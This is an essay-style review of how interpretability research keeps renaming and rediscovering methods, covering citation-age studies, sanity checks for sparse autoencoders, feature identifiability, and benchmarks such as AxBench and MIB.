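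A missing citation doesn't always mean that researchers were unaware of each other. When a reader suggested that the inventors of causal scrubbing had overlooked closely related work by Geiger's group, one of the inventors replied that they had known that work well, considered their own importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. It was also unclear how different the methods were. One researcher had listed four differences, but someone else pointed out that only one still held after a paper that Geiger's group released in January 2023. The first researcher agreed that the methods had become closer, but by then thought that their interventions differed more than the list suggested.

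Casper's objection to the name "contrast consistent search" is stronger. This 2022 method trains a classifier on a model's activations for paired true and false statements. He pointed out that the paper calls its classifier a probe without discussing the literature on probing, and that "contrastive probing" would have described the method better. Readers who knew about probing could have understood that name immediately.

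Some readers defended duplicated work as useful in itself. Others made the milder point that academics often have two names for one idea and usually cope. On that view, Casper needed to show that isolation had caused confusion or wasted effort, not just list missing citations. Casper answered that the different terms had confused him, and that disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods that the safety community lacked.

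### Simultaneous papers and conference rules

The preprints that introduced the names "task vector" and "function vector" both appeared in October 2023, so neither group could have adopted the other's term before publishing, however widely its members read. One likely reason both names survived is that each was already in a title and in the work that followed, and neither group had an obvious duty to switch to the other's term.

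Conference rules may prolong this kind of duplication. Machine-learning conferences commonly treat papers that appeared in the few months before a deadline as concurrent, and excuse authors from comparing their work with them. This reasonably spares authors from rerunning experiments because of a paper posted last week, but it also lets them acknowledge a similar finding in one sentence without working out how it relates to their own. Hendel and colleagues treated Merullo's paper in much this way, though there is no evidence that a rule led them to do so, and comparing the two methods would have been a substantial project.

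The ACL's former policy on preprints had a better-documented effect, but on where people published rather than on what they named. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to the venues where NLP researchers would have reviewed their work. Michael Saxon complained in 2023 that such policies put early-career researchers at a disadvantage in posting and publicising their papers. The ACL had dropped the policy by 2024.

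### Rewards for a name

A distinctive name can attract attention, and the clearest example is the name of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" partly because students and funders were looking for it. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, reported in 2024 that when he asked people who had not yet started a PhD what excited them most, they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability.

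The same incentive may apply to individual methods, though this is an inference from how academic careers work. A new name gives later authors something to cite, and a paper that presents its vector as a variant of someone else's may look like a smaller contribution. Nobody has measured whether interpretability papers with new names get more citations than comparable papers without them. In work on activation vectors, Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused Ilharco's term when they could have invented one, which is some evidence against the incentive.

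### Do researchers forget older papers?

Researchers will also miss an existing name if they rarely read old papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) calls the failure to cite enough good, relevant older work "citational amnesia". It says nobody can measure this directly, because someone would have to judge which papers were good and relevant, and how many citations were enough. The study, which covers 71,500 NLP papers, therefore measures the age of the papers they cite.

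Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, analysed about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. The average age of a cited work in NLP fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.15 in 2022, and the share of citations to work at least ten years old fell from 14% to under 4%. References also became more recent in the other three AI fields they examined, while the average age in the rest of computer science hardly changed. They attribute the decline to how fast AI research moves rather than to a bias peculiar to NLP.

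Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that the number of papers per year grows at a constant rate $g$, and that authors choose what to cite at random from everything already published. There are then fewer papers of each greater age $a$, in proportion to $e^{-ga}$, and the average age of a cited paper is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-ga}\,da}{\int_0^\infty e^{-ga}\,da} = \frac{1}{g}.$$

The number of NLP preprints in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold in nine years, which gives $g = \ln(32)/9 \approx 0.39$ and an average reference age of 2.6 years. The real average was more than twice that. The calculation exaggerates the effect because many older NLP papers never appeared as preprints, but it shows that references can become much more recent even without any bias against old work.

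Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Citation Amnesia*. They compared NLP with 20 broad fields, using a sample from a database of about 240 million papers. NLP had the lowest average citation age, 9.44 years, and its citation of older work had fallen by 12.8% from a peak in 2015. To test whether growth was responsible, they divided the average citation age by $\log(V+1)$, where $V$ is the number of papers, and still found a decline of 10.4%.

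This adjustment can show a decline even when nobody's citation habits have changed. If authors in a growing field kept citing papers that were ten years old on average while output rose from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, the logarithm of output would grow by a third and the adjusted measure would fall by 25%. Growth therefore remains a good explanation for much of the trend, although Wahle and colleagues may be right that other pressures, such as reviewers who expect recent references, contribute to it.

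The trend toward citing recent work fits some cases of renaming better than others. The entanglement literature was five to eight years old when Olah and colleagues published their papers on mixed neurons, so the trend could have contributed to its neglect. But the activation patching papers that Nanda's guide failed to credit were only two years old, which is recent by any of these measures. A reading guide that starts in 2021 keeps students from finding older work more directly than a general preference for new papers does.

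### AI-written research

Language models can also produce new names for old methods. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work resembling 50 AI-written research documents, made up of 36 new proposals and 14 documents that other researchers had published as showcases. The experts gave the highest similarity score to documents whose method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and the next highest to those that combined large parts of two or three papers without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed one of these two scores for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors raises the share to 36%.

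One proposal matched a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty, but used the term "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a standard term for a table of connection strengths). The new term is misleading because it suggests a new idea, and searching for it would not lead to the 2023 paper. Experts in an earlier study had read the same proposal without noticing the source, probably because they were told to rate its novelty and feasibility.

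The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show that AI systems duplicate more than people do. The experts also knew they were looking for plagiarism, which may have raised their scores. In four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more.

Gupta and Pruthi next tested whether software could find the sources. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were given a proposal together with its source, each recognised about 89% of the matches. When they had to search an academic database for the source, GPT-4o caught 68.5% and Claude 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an AI search system for scientific papers, caught none of the 36 they were given. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test did not measure false alarms. The models were much better at recognising a renamed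 method than at finding it, and human readers also have trouble finding a method under an unfamiliar name.

AI systems may also lead researchers to the same idea independently. The software that Gupta and Pruthi used normally generates 4,000 ideas per topic and keeps about 200 after removing near-duplicates. They generated 500 per topic and kept 138, so eight times as many attempts produced only about 45% more distinct ideas. If many researchers ask the same model similar questions, some will probably get the same suggestion, and each may give it a different name.

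All these figures come from models released in 2024. Models in 2026 are far more capable, so 24% is not an estimate of how often they would copy earlier work. Better models could disguise copied work more convincingly, but they could also search more thoroughly. The 89% result suggests that researchers could have a model compare a new method directly with a large set of candidate papers instead of relying on keywords. Whether AI adds more duplicate names than it removes will depend heavily on whether authors run such a check before they publish.

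### Signs that the communities are merging

The two communities now overlap much more than they did in 2022. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, small nonprofit groups and several universities. Nanda, Geiger, Casper and Todd are among them. Mechanistic workshops now invite established NLP researchers to speak, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the early clash led to a productive dialogue. But their history relies partly on Saphra and Wiegreffe's, so it is not independent confirmation.

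A shared label is weaker evidence that two research communities have merged than shared papers are. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that NLP researchers were increasingly calling their work mechanistic, but warned that the shared label hid a division that still led to duplicated research. Mechanistic researchers had started to submit to general machine-learning conferences but still mostly avoided specialised NLP venues. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged that academics had not widely adopted the term.

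Mechanistic interpretability researchers may still be overlooking work from the wider field of explainable AI. A reader responding to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) asked why the mechanistic community mostly ignored research by people who did not use its label, including a large literature on the problems the essay discussed.

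## What repeated discovery costs and what it contributes

In his 2023 post *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper argued that separate names lead researchers to repeat work. One way to test this is to look for lessons about method published in 2018 or 2019 that other researchers had to relearn on newer tools. The best candidates concern sparse autoencoders, and they only partly support Casper's claim. Researchers had run the right checks on early sparse autoencoders and got reassuring results. The results changed when researchers used larger models and a different autoencoder design.

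### Features in untrained networks

Reading a word's part of speech from a network's activations with a probe does not by itself show that the network learned grammar. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed three kinds of network, trained in eight ways, for ten simple properties of sentences. Untrained networks, used as a baseline, beat many of the trained ones on several tasks.

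Zhang and Bowman (2018) worked out why in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech or a more detailed grammatical label. With about 50,000 labelled sentences, an untrained LSTM with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on the detailed labels. With 1% of the sentences, it did worse than every trained model and worse than giving each word its most common label.

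Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network scrambles its input but keeps the information in it. A probe with enough training examples can then recognise the neighbouring words and memorise the labels that go with them. They tested this by training probes to identify nearby words, and the probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

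$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

In part-of-speech tagging, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real labels (97.2%) but scored 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. The control also complicated a comparison between layers of ELMo, a language model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

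Six years later, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) reported a similar test on sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so a high score did not show that a feature came from training. The scores still carried some information, because they fell to near chance when the researchers replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise.

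Sparse autoencoder researchers had already compared trained models with random ones, so this was not simply a lesson learned twice. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the comparison on one-layer transformers, and the scores clearly separated trained from random. In 2024, another group found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores from the smallest random models, but found that the gap narrowed as the models grew. These researchers could not have learned from papers on LSTMs at what size the comparison would stop working for language models.

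The older work could have helped them interpret the result, however. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an autoencoder can still find it. This account is simplified because real networks are not linear. Heap and colleagues also leave open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or also add to it. Still, the account resembles Zhang and Bowman's explanation and suggests that features from a random network should mostly represent particular words. This roughly matches the results, in which features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

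A researcher who knew the 2018 result might therefore have started by testing whether features represent more than single words. Heap and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on image models as the precedent for their check, but they cite none of the three papers on probing. A shared vocabulary might have led them to those papers and to a better measurement, but they would still have had to run the experiment.

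### Random parts in the autoencoder

Hewitt and Liang's control is harder to transfer because it needs labels, and sparse autoencoders train without any. The closest equivalent is to prevent part of the autoencoder from learning and measure how much its scores fall. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) either fixed the feature directions at random values, let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start, or fixed the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.

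The paper concludes that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. On average, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained autoencoders, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.72. Causal editing tests whether changing features can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The separate results for Gemma-2-2B are less dramatic.

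| Test and type of autoencoder | Fully trained | Limited movement | Random directions | Random activation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, JumpReLU | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing, BatchTopK | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Only the version with limited movement comes close on both tests, and its directions could still move enough to learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees. It could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start, compared with about 0.02 by chance in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The fully random versions are a better test of what an autoencoder can do without learning its features, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table. The gap was small on some other tests.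 For example, when a probe had to recognise a concept from a single feature, random directions matched fully trained ones at one sparsity setting, with a score of 0.70.

Researchers who still call their tool a probe have kept using control tasks. Barez and colleagues teach them in their 2026 survey. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to activations from a model's written reasoning, using probes to predict which activations will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score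 is 1.

This is some evidence that a shared name helps later researchers learn from earlier work, but it is not conclusive, because control tasks are also better suited to probes than to autoencoders.

### Different seeds, different features

The second lesson is about whether data can determine a network's features at all. Suppose two independent factors $z$ follow a standard normal distribution and produce the data $x = Dz$. For any rotation $R$,

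$$x = Dz = (DR^\top)(Rz),$$

and the rotated factors $Rz$ have exactly the same distribution as $z$. The directions in $D$ and those in $DR^\top$ fit the data equally well, so no amount of data can show which are the original ones.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who trained thousands of models to compare disentanglement methods, proved a much more general result in 2019. Without further assumptions about the data or the model, no unsupervised method is guaranteed to recover the underlying factors. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this result to sparse autoencoders. They also cite a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen for the same point, so the disentanglement literature was not the first to make it either.

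Sparse autoencoders also assume that few features are active at once. In the example, if only one factor is ever active, the data lie along two lines. The original directions then describe each point with one coefficient, while rotated ones generally need two. Sparsity can therefore identify the right directions, although it does not always do so. This means Locatello's theorem does not prove that sparse autoencoders must fail.

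For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features met this standard, and in a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

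Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other autoencoder responded to short strings inside longer words. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other autoencoder.

Researchers had made this check before, as with random networks, and got a better result. Work from 2024 found that autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared over 90% of their features. Those autoencoders were smaller and used an older design. Paulo and Belrose also found that design more stable than TopK, a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. No one could have predicted the 42%, or which design would be more stable, from Locatello's theorem.

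Paulo and Belrose do not cite Locatello, and they offer a different explanation. The training objective has many local optima, where no small change improves the result, and different seeds end up in different ones. This differs from the problem in the theorem, where several sets of features fit equally well and better training cannot choose between them. If training is getting stuck instead, a better method might find the right set.

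An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that training is at least part of the problem. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, so the data were sufficient to recover them. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each one, recovered three of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7 to 9%, mostly directions that were among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not show how many directions each had recovered.

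TopK did best here, which is surprising because its features depended heavily on the seed in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The difference could be because the artificial directions were independent of one another, while real features may not be. Whatever the reason, results from one design or kind of data don't reliably predict results from another.

Knowing the disentanglement literature might still have lowered researchers' expectations. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote about the hope of identifying and enumerating all the features in a model. That would require the model to have one correct list of features, and Locatello's theorem had cast doubt on this kind of assumption three years earlier.

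Researchers who study circuits borrowed the statistical term for this problem, which gave them a question to test, but they still needed their own experiment to learn how bad the problem was. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested two candidate algorithms by interchange interventions and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the neurons.

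### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about 5 in every 100 tests come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from neural networks. In the earliest, from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that saliency maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. The paper lists comparable results for probes (2021) and for sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction (all 2025). It also includes a small demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether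 a review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations are an easy case, and the paper says a standard correction would remove them. Results that far exceed chance but are no better than those from a random network are harder. For these, the paper recommends choosing a comparison that fits the claim. For example, reinitialising one block of the network tests something different from randomising all of it.

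The analogy is imperfect because the dead salmon was not judging anyone's emotions, whereas a random transformer still passes on information about the words it receives. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder may be describing this simple computation correctly. In that case, a feature for a single word in a random network is a false positive only if someone claims that the network learned it.

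"Dead salmon" could also become a homonym if researchers used it for every unreliable explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* limits the term to cases where a method finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The paper distinguishes statistical noise from explanations that fit badly, multiple explanations that fit equally well, and measurements that don't match the claim. These problems need different remedies. For example, correcting for multiple comparisons would not rule out any of Méloux's 85 circuits, because they all work perfectly.

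Adebayo's lesson did spread under a shared name, "sanity check", which refers to the test rather than the methods tested. His paper was titled *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Heap and colleagues cite him and call their own comparison a sanity check, and Korznikov and colleagues use the phrase in their title. Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders have little in common, so merging names for methods would not have connected them, but a name for the check could because the check applies to both.

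### Forty methods from 34 people

The lessons above come from individual cases, and evidence about the field as a whole is thin. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The respondents named 40 methods in six classes. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, had 24 mentions across 16 methods. Eight respondents (23.5%) had not known which method to choose.

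The survey provides little evidence about duplication. Forty methods could be forty different tools, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of the variety may reflect different tasks. They did not ask whether any of the methods were equivalent. The 34 respondents were not a random sample, since about 70% worked in universities and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who could not choose might be anywhere from about 12 to 40%. Only four respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides almost no evidence about activation vectors.

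The same paper also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation and interpretability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. In a spot check, the model agreed with human readers on 22 of 25 answers. If few papers define their goal, it is hard to tell whether two methods have the same goal, which makes unnoticed duplication more likely. The figures do not measure how much duplication there is.

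### What duplicated work contributes

Two groups that find the same thing independently give better evidence than one group. Suppose each of two studies has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in 25. If both rely on the same faulty test, that chance could be as high as one in five.

Two groups found that one vector could stand in for a prompt of examples, which one group called a task vector and the other a function vector. They used different methods and partly different models, so a quirk of either method is unlikely to explain the shared result. If two groups score sparse autoencoder features in the same way, their agreement counts for less, because the random-network results could undermine both.

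Independent studies that reach the same result count as replication only once someone notices that the results match. Readers who think task vectors and function vectors are unrelated discoveries will see two findings, each supported by one study, instead of one finding supported by two. Different names can therefore delay the benefit of independent work, though they don't eliminate it.

Merton's observation that a published discovery can get lost until someone repeats it is also an argument for redundancy. If each report of a finding has a 30% chance of reaching a given researcher, three independent reports have a 66% chance that at least one will. Different names may even help, because papers on saliency maps and papers on probing reach different readers. For example, in 2018 researchers in both areas separately began comparing their results with those from untrained networks. Heap and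 colleagues, who made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders, cite only the work on saliency maps. If only the probing researchers had used this baseline, it might have taken longer to reach work on sparse autoencoders.

One reader who valued reinvention thought Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it in his post. Casper replied that he knew of no strong version and asked for one. Another reader argued that researchers often publish on the same idea but much less often do exactly the same technical work.

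The cases here mostly support that last point. Heap's experiment differed from Zhang and Bowman's, and Paulo and Belrose measured something that Locatello's theorem leaves open. But the defence is weaker for ideas than for experiments. An experiment on a new kind of model is useful even if its author has read no earlier work, while a theory that someone else has already worked out adds much less. Another commenter on the post, writing about theories of causality, warned that people who do not know what hundreds of others have tried are unlikely to produce something new.

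None of these studies measures the total loss from duplicated work. To do so, someone would have to identify the duplicated projects, estimate the time they took, and subtract their value as replication. The checks themselves take little computing time. Each autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Most of the harm from running a check late probably comes from the work that other researchers base on misleading scores in the meantime.

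## Shared benchmarks and what they settle

The papers that introduced function vectors and in-context vectors tested them on such different tasks that readers could not compare the published scores. Brumley and colleagues had to rerun both methods to compare them, and in 2024 they called for a single benchmark for all such interventions. A benchmark tests every method with the same models, data, tuning budget and metric. It can connect separately named methods because their developers have to run them side by side, and a surprising tie or gap gives researchers a reason to look at how the methods differ.

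### Equal conditions and hidden answers

Metric learning, a branch of machine learning that trains networks to place similar images close together, shows what can happen when methods are compared under unequal conditions. Papers from the four years before 2020 reported large gains, often more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim then retrained old and new methods under the same conditions, much as Locatello's group had done for disentanglement a year earlier. They found that many papers had used a stronger network than the baselines they claimed to beat, or had tuned their settings on the test images. With the same network, output size and automated search for settings, the gains nearly vanished, and a training objective from 2006 did about as well as recent ones. The papers had credited their newly named objectives with improvements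 that came largely from other parts of the system.

Equal conditions don't stop researchers from tuning a method until it fits a public test. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, prevents this by hiding the answers. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have collected proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released. They publish only the amino-acid sequences, and research groups submit predictions before the structures come out. The main score is

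$$\mathrm{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4},$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within $d$ ångströms of their true position. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, the score is 82.5.

The regular rounds showed that scores on the hardest proteins improved little for years, whatever individual papers reported. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020, other groups had little reason to suspect that it had been tuned to the test structures, because those were still secret. The organisers have since put more weight on harder problems, such as complexes of several molecules.

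Interpretability has no equivalent of the laboratory structure, because nobody can independently measure the correct explanation of a language model and withhold it until the deadline. Benchmarks in the field therefore score what a researcher can do with an explanation or a vector.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with most of the steering methods that calculate or learn a single direction. It took its concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it.

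In the detection test, a method had to recognise texts that expressed the concept. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it to include the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the score was their harmonic mean:

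$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. For each concept, five instructions were used to choose the steering strength and five others to measure the result.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
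| LoReFT (learned edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The scores are averages over both models. Prompting came first in steering by a wide margin, mostly because of the larger model. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper. It did far better than the older single-direction methods because they trained it to detect and steer at the same time.

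The classifier and the difference in means almost tied on detection, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. In Im and Li's smaller comparison, the classifier's vector was much shorter, which might have explained its weak steering. Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to length one and then tuned the strength, and the classifier still steered worse, so the vector's direction seems to matter.

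The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a baseline that only counted words, without using the model's internals, scored 0.914. A language model wrote the texts after being told to include a concept, and such texts tend to contain telltale words.

The poor result for sparse autoencoders drew the most attention, and it depends partly on the feature labels. Wu and colleagues used automatic descriptions of what each feature represents, which they acknowledge are often shallow. Choosing the feature that best separated the training texts instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

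Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels with tags that people put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as *baseball*. They matched autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B to these tags and kept at most the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. This shows that some autoencoder features steer well. It doesn't show that autoencoders match LoRA, because they tested well-matched features on new, simpler concepts, while LoRA's score came from the original, unscreened list. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier.

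Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave some answers a zero for the target concept even though they plainly contained it. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one such mistake reduces an otherwise perfect answer's score to zero.

### Circuits and causal variables

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores methods for explaining a model. It has two tracks, one close to causal mediation analysis and the other to work on interchange interventions.

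In the first track, a method has to find a small circuit that is enough for a task such as two-digit arithmetic. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for a contrasting input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component disabled. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that help the model do a task, and others wanted every component that affects it, including those that make it worse. So they defined two scores, where $C_k$ is a circuit containing a share $k$ of the network's connections:

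$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.8 at every size and another's have 1.2. Both methods have a CMD of 0.2, but their CPRs are 0.8 and 1.2, because the first method's circuits do the task less strongly than the full model and the second's do it more strongly. Building the benchmark thus exposed two meanings of "faithfulness" that didn't have to be resolved in individual papers.

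The best method overall used gradients taken at several steps between two inputs to estimate the effect of patching each connection. It often beat exact patching, the method it approximates. On the task of identifying the recipient in a sentence, both did well in GPT-2 (CMDs of 0.03 for the estimate and 0.02 for exact patching), but in a small Qwen model exact patching did much worse (0.49, against 0.02 for the estimate). Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may account for some of the gap. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, but a method that considered many at once did not come first either.

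They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which is the closest equivalent the field has to the laboratory-determined protein structures that CASP scores predictions against. The best method scored 0.81 on that model, where a perfect ranking of the connections would score 1.

In the second track, a method has to find the part of an activation that represents a particular variable, such as the country a city is in. Exchanging that part between two runs should change the answer about the country and leave other answers unchanged. The table gives the percentage of exchanges with the expected result in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Its last two rows come from a contest held later in 2025.

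| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Individual neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Simple nonlinear variant | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| Variant with an extra network | 83 | 70 | 72 |

Distributed alignment search performed best of the original methods. It should outperform autoencoders, because it learns its directions from the hypothesis under test, while an autoencoder learns its features without any information about the task. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against autoencoders. When researchers used the same procedure to select neurons and autoencoder features, the neurons did at least as well on most variables.

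Every method did badly at finding the carried digit in addition. The low scores don't show whether the methods were too weak or the models don't add by carrying a digit at all.

In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which compares more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight measures. They found that better scores on the usual training measures did not reliably bring better results in practice. For instance, Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small sets of features inside larger ones, did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. SAEBench evaluates only sparse autoencoders, so it can't show whether a different kind of method would have done better.

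The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB's private test set for a public contest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables. Combining several existing ways of scoring connections worked well, though no method won on both CPR and CMD. One combination raised the CPR for recipient identification in GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43, but its CMD was slightly worse than the best earlier result.

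The team in the other track added nonlinear steps to distributed alignment search and achieved the large gains shown in the table's last rows. Its two variants nearly tied, although one trained with an extra network that can represent far more complicated relationships. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. A private test set doesn't guard against this, because a method that has learned the variable will also do well on new examples. Ruling it out would require controls like Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

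### Newer methods and side effects

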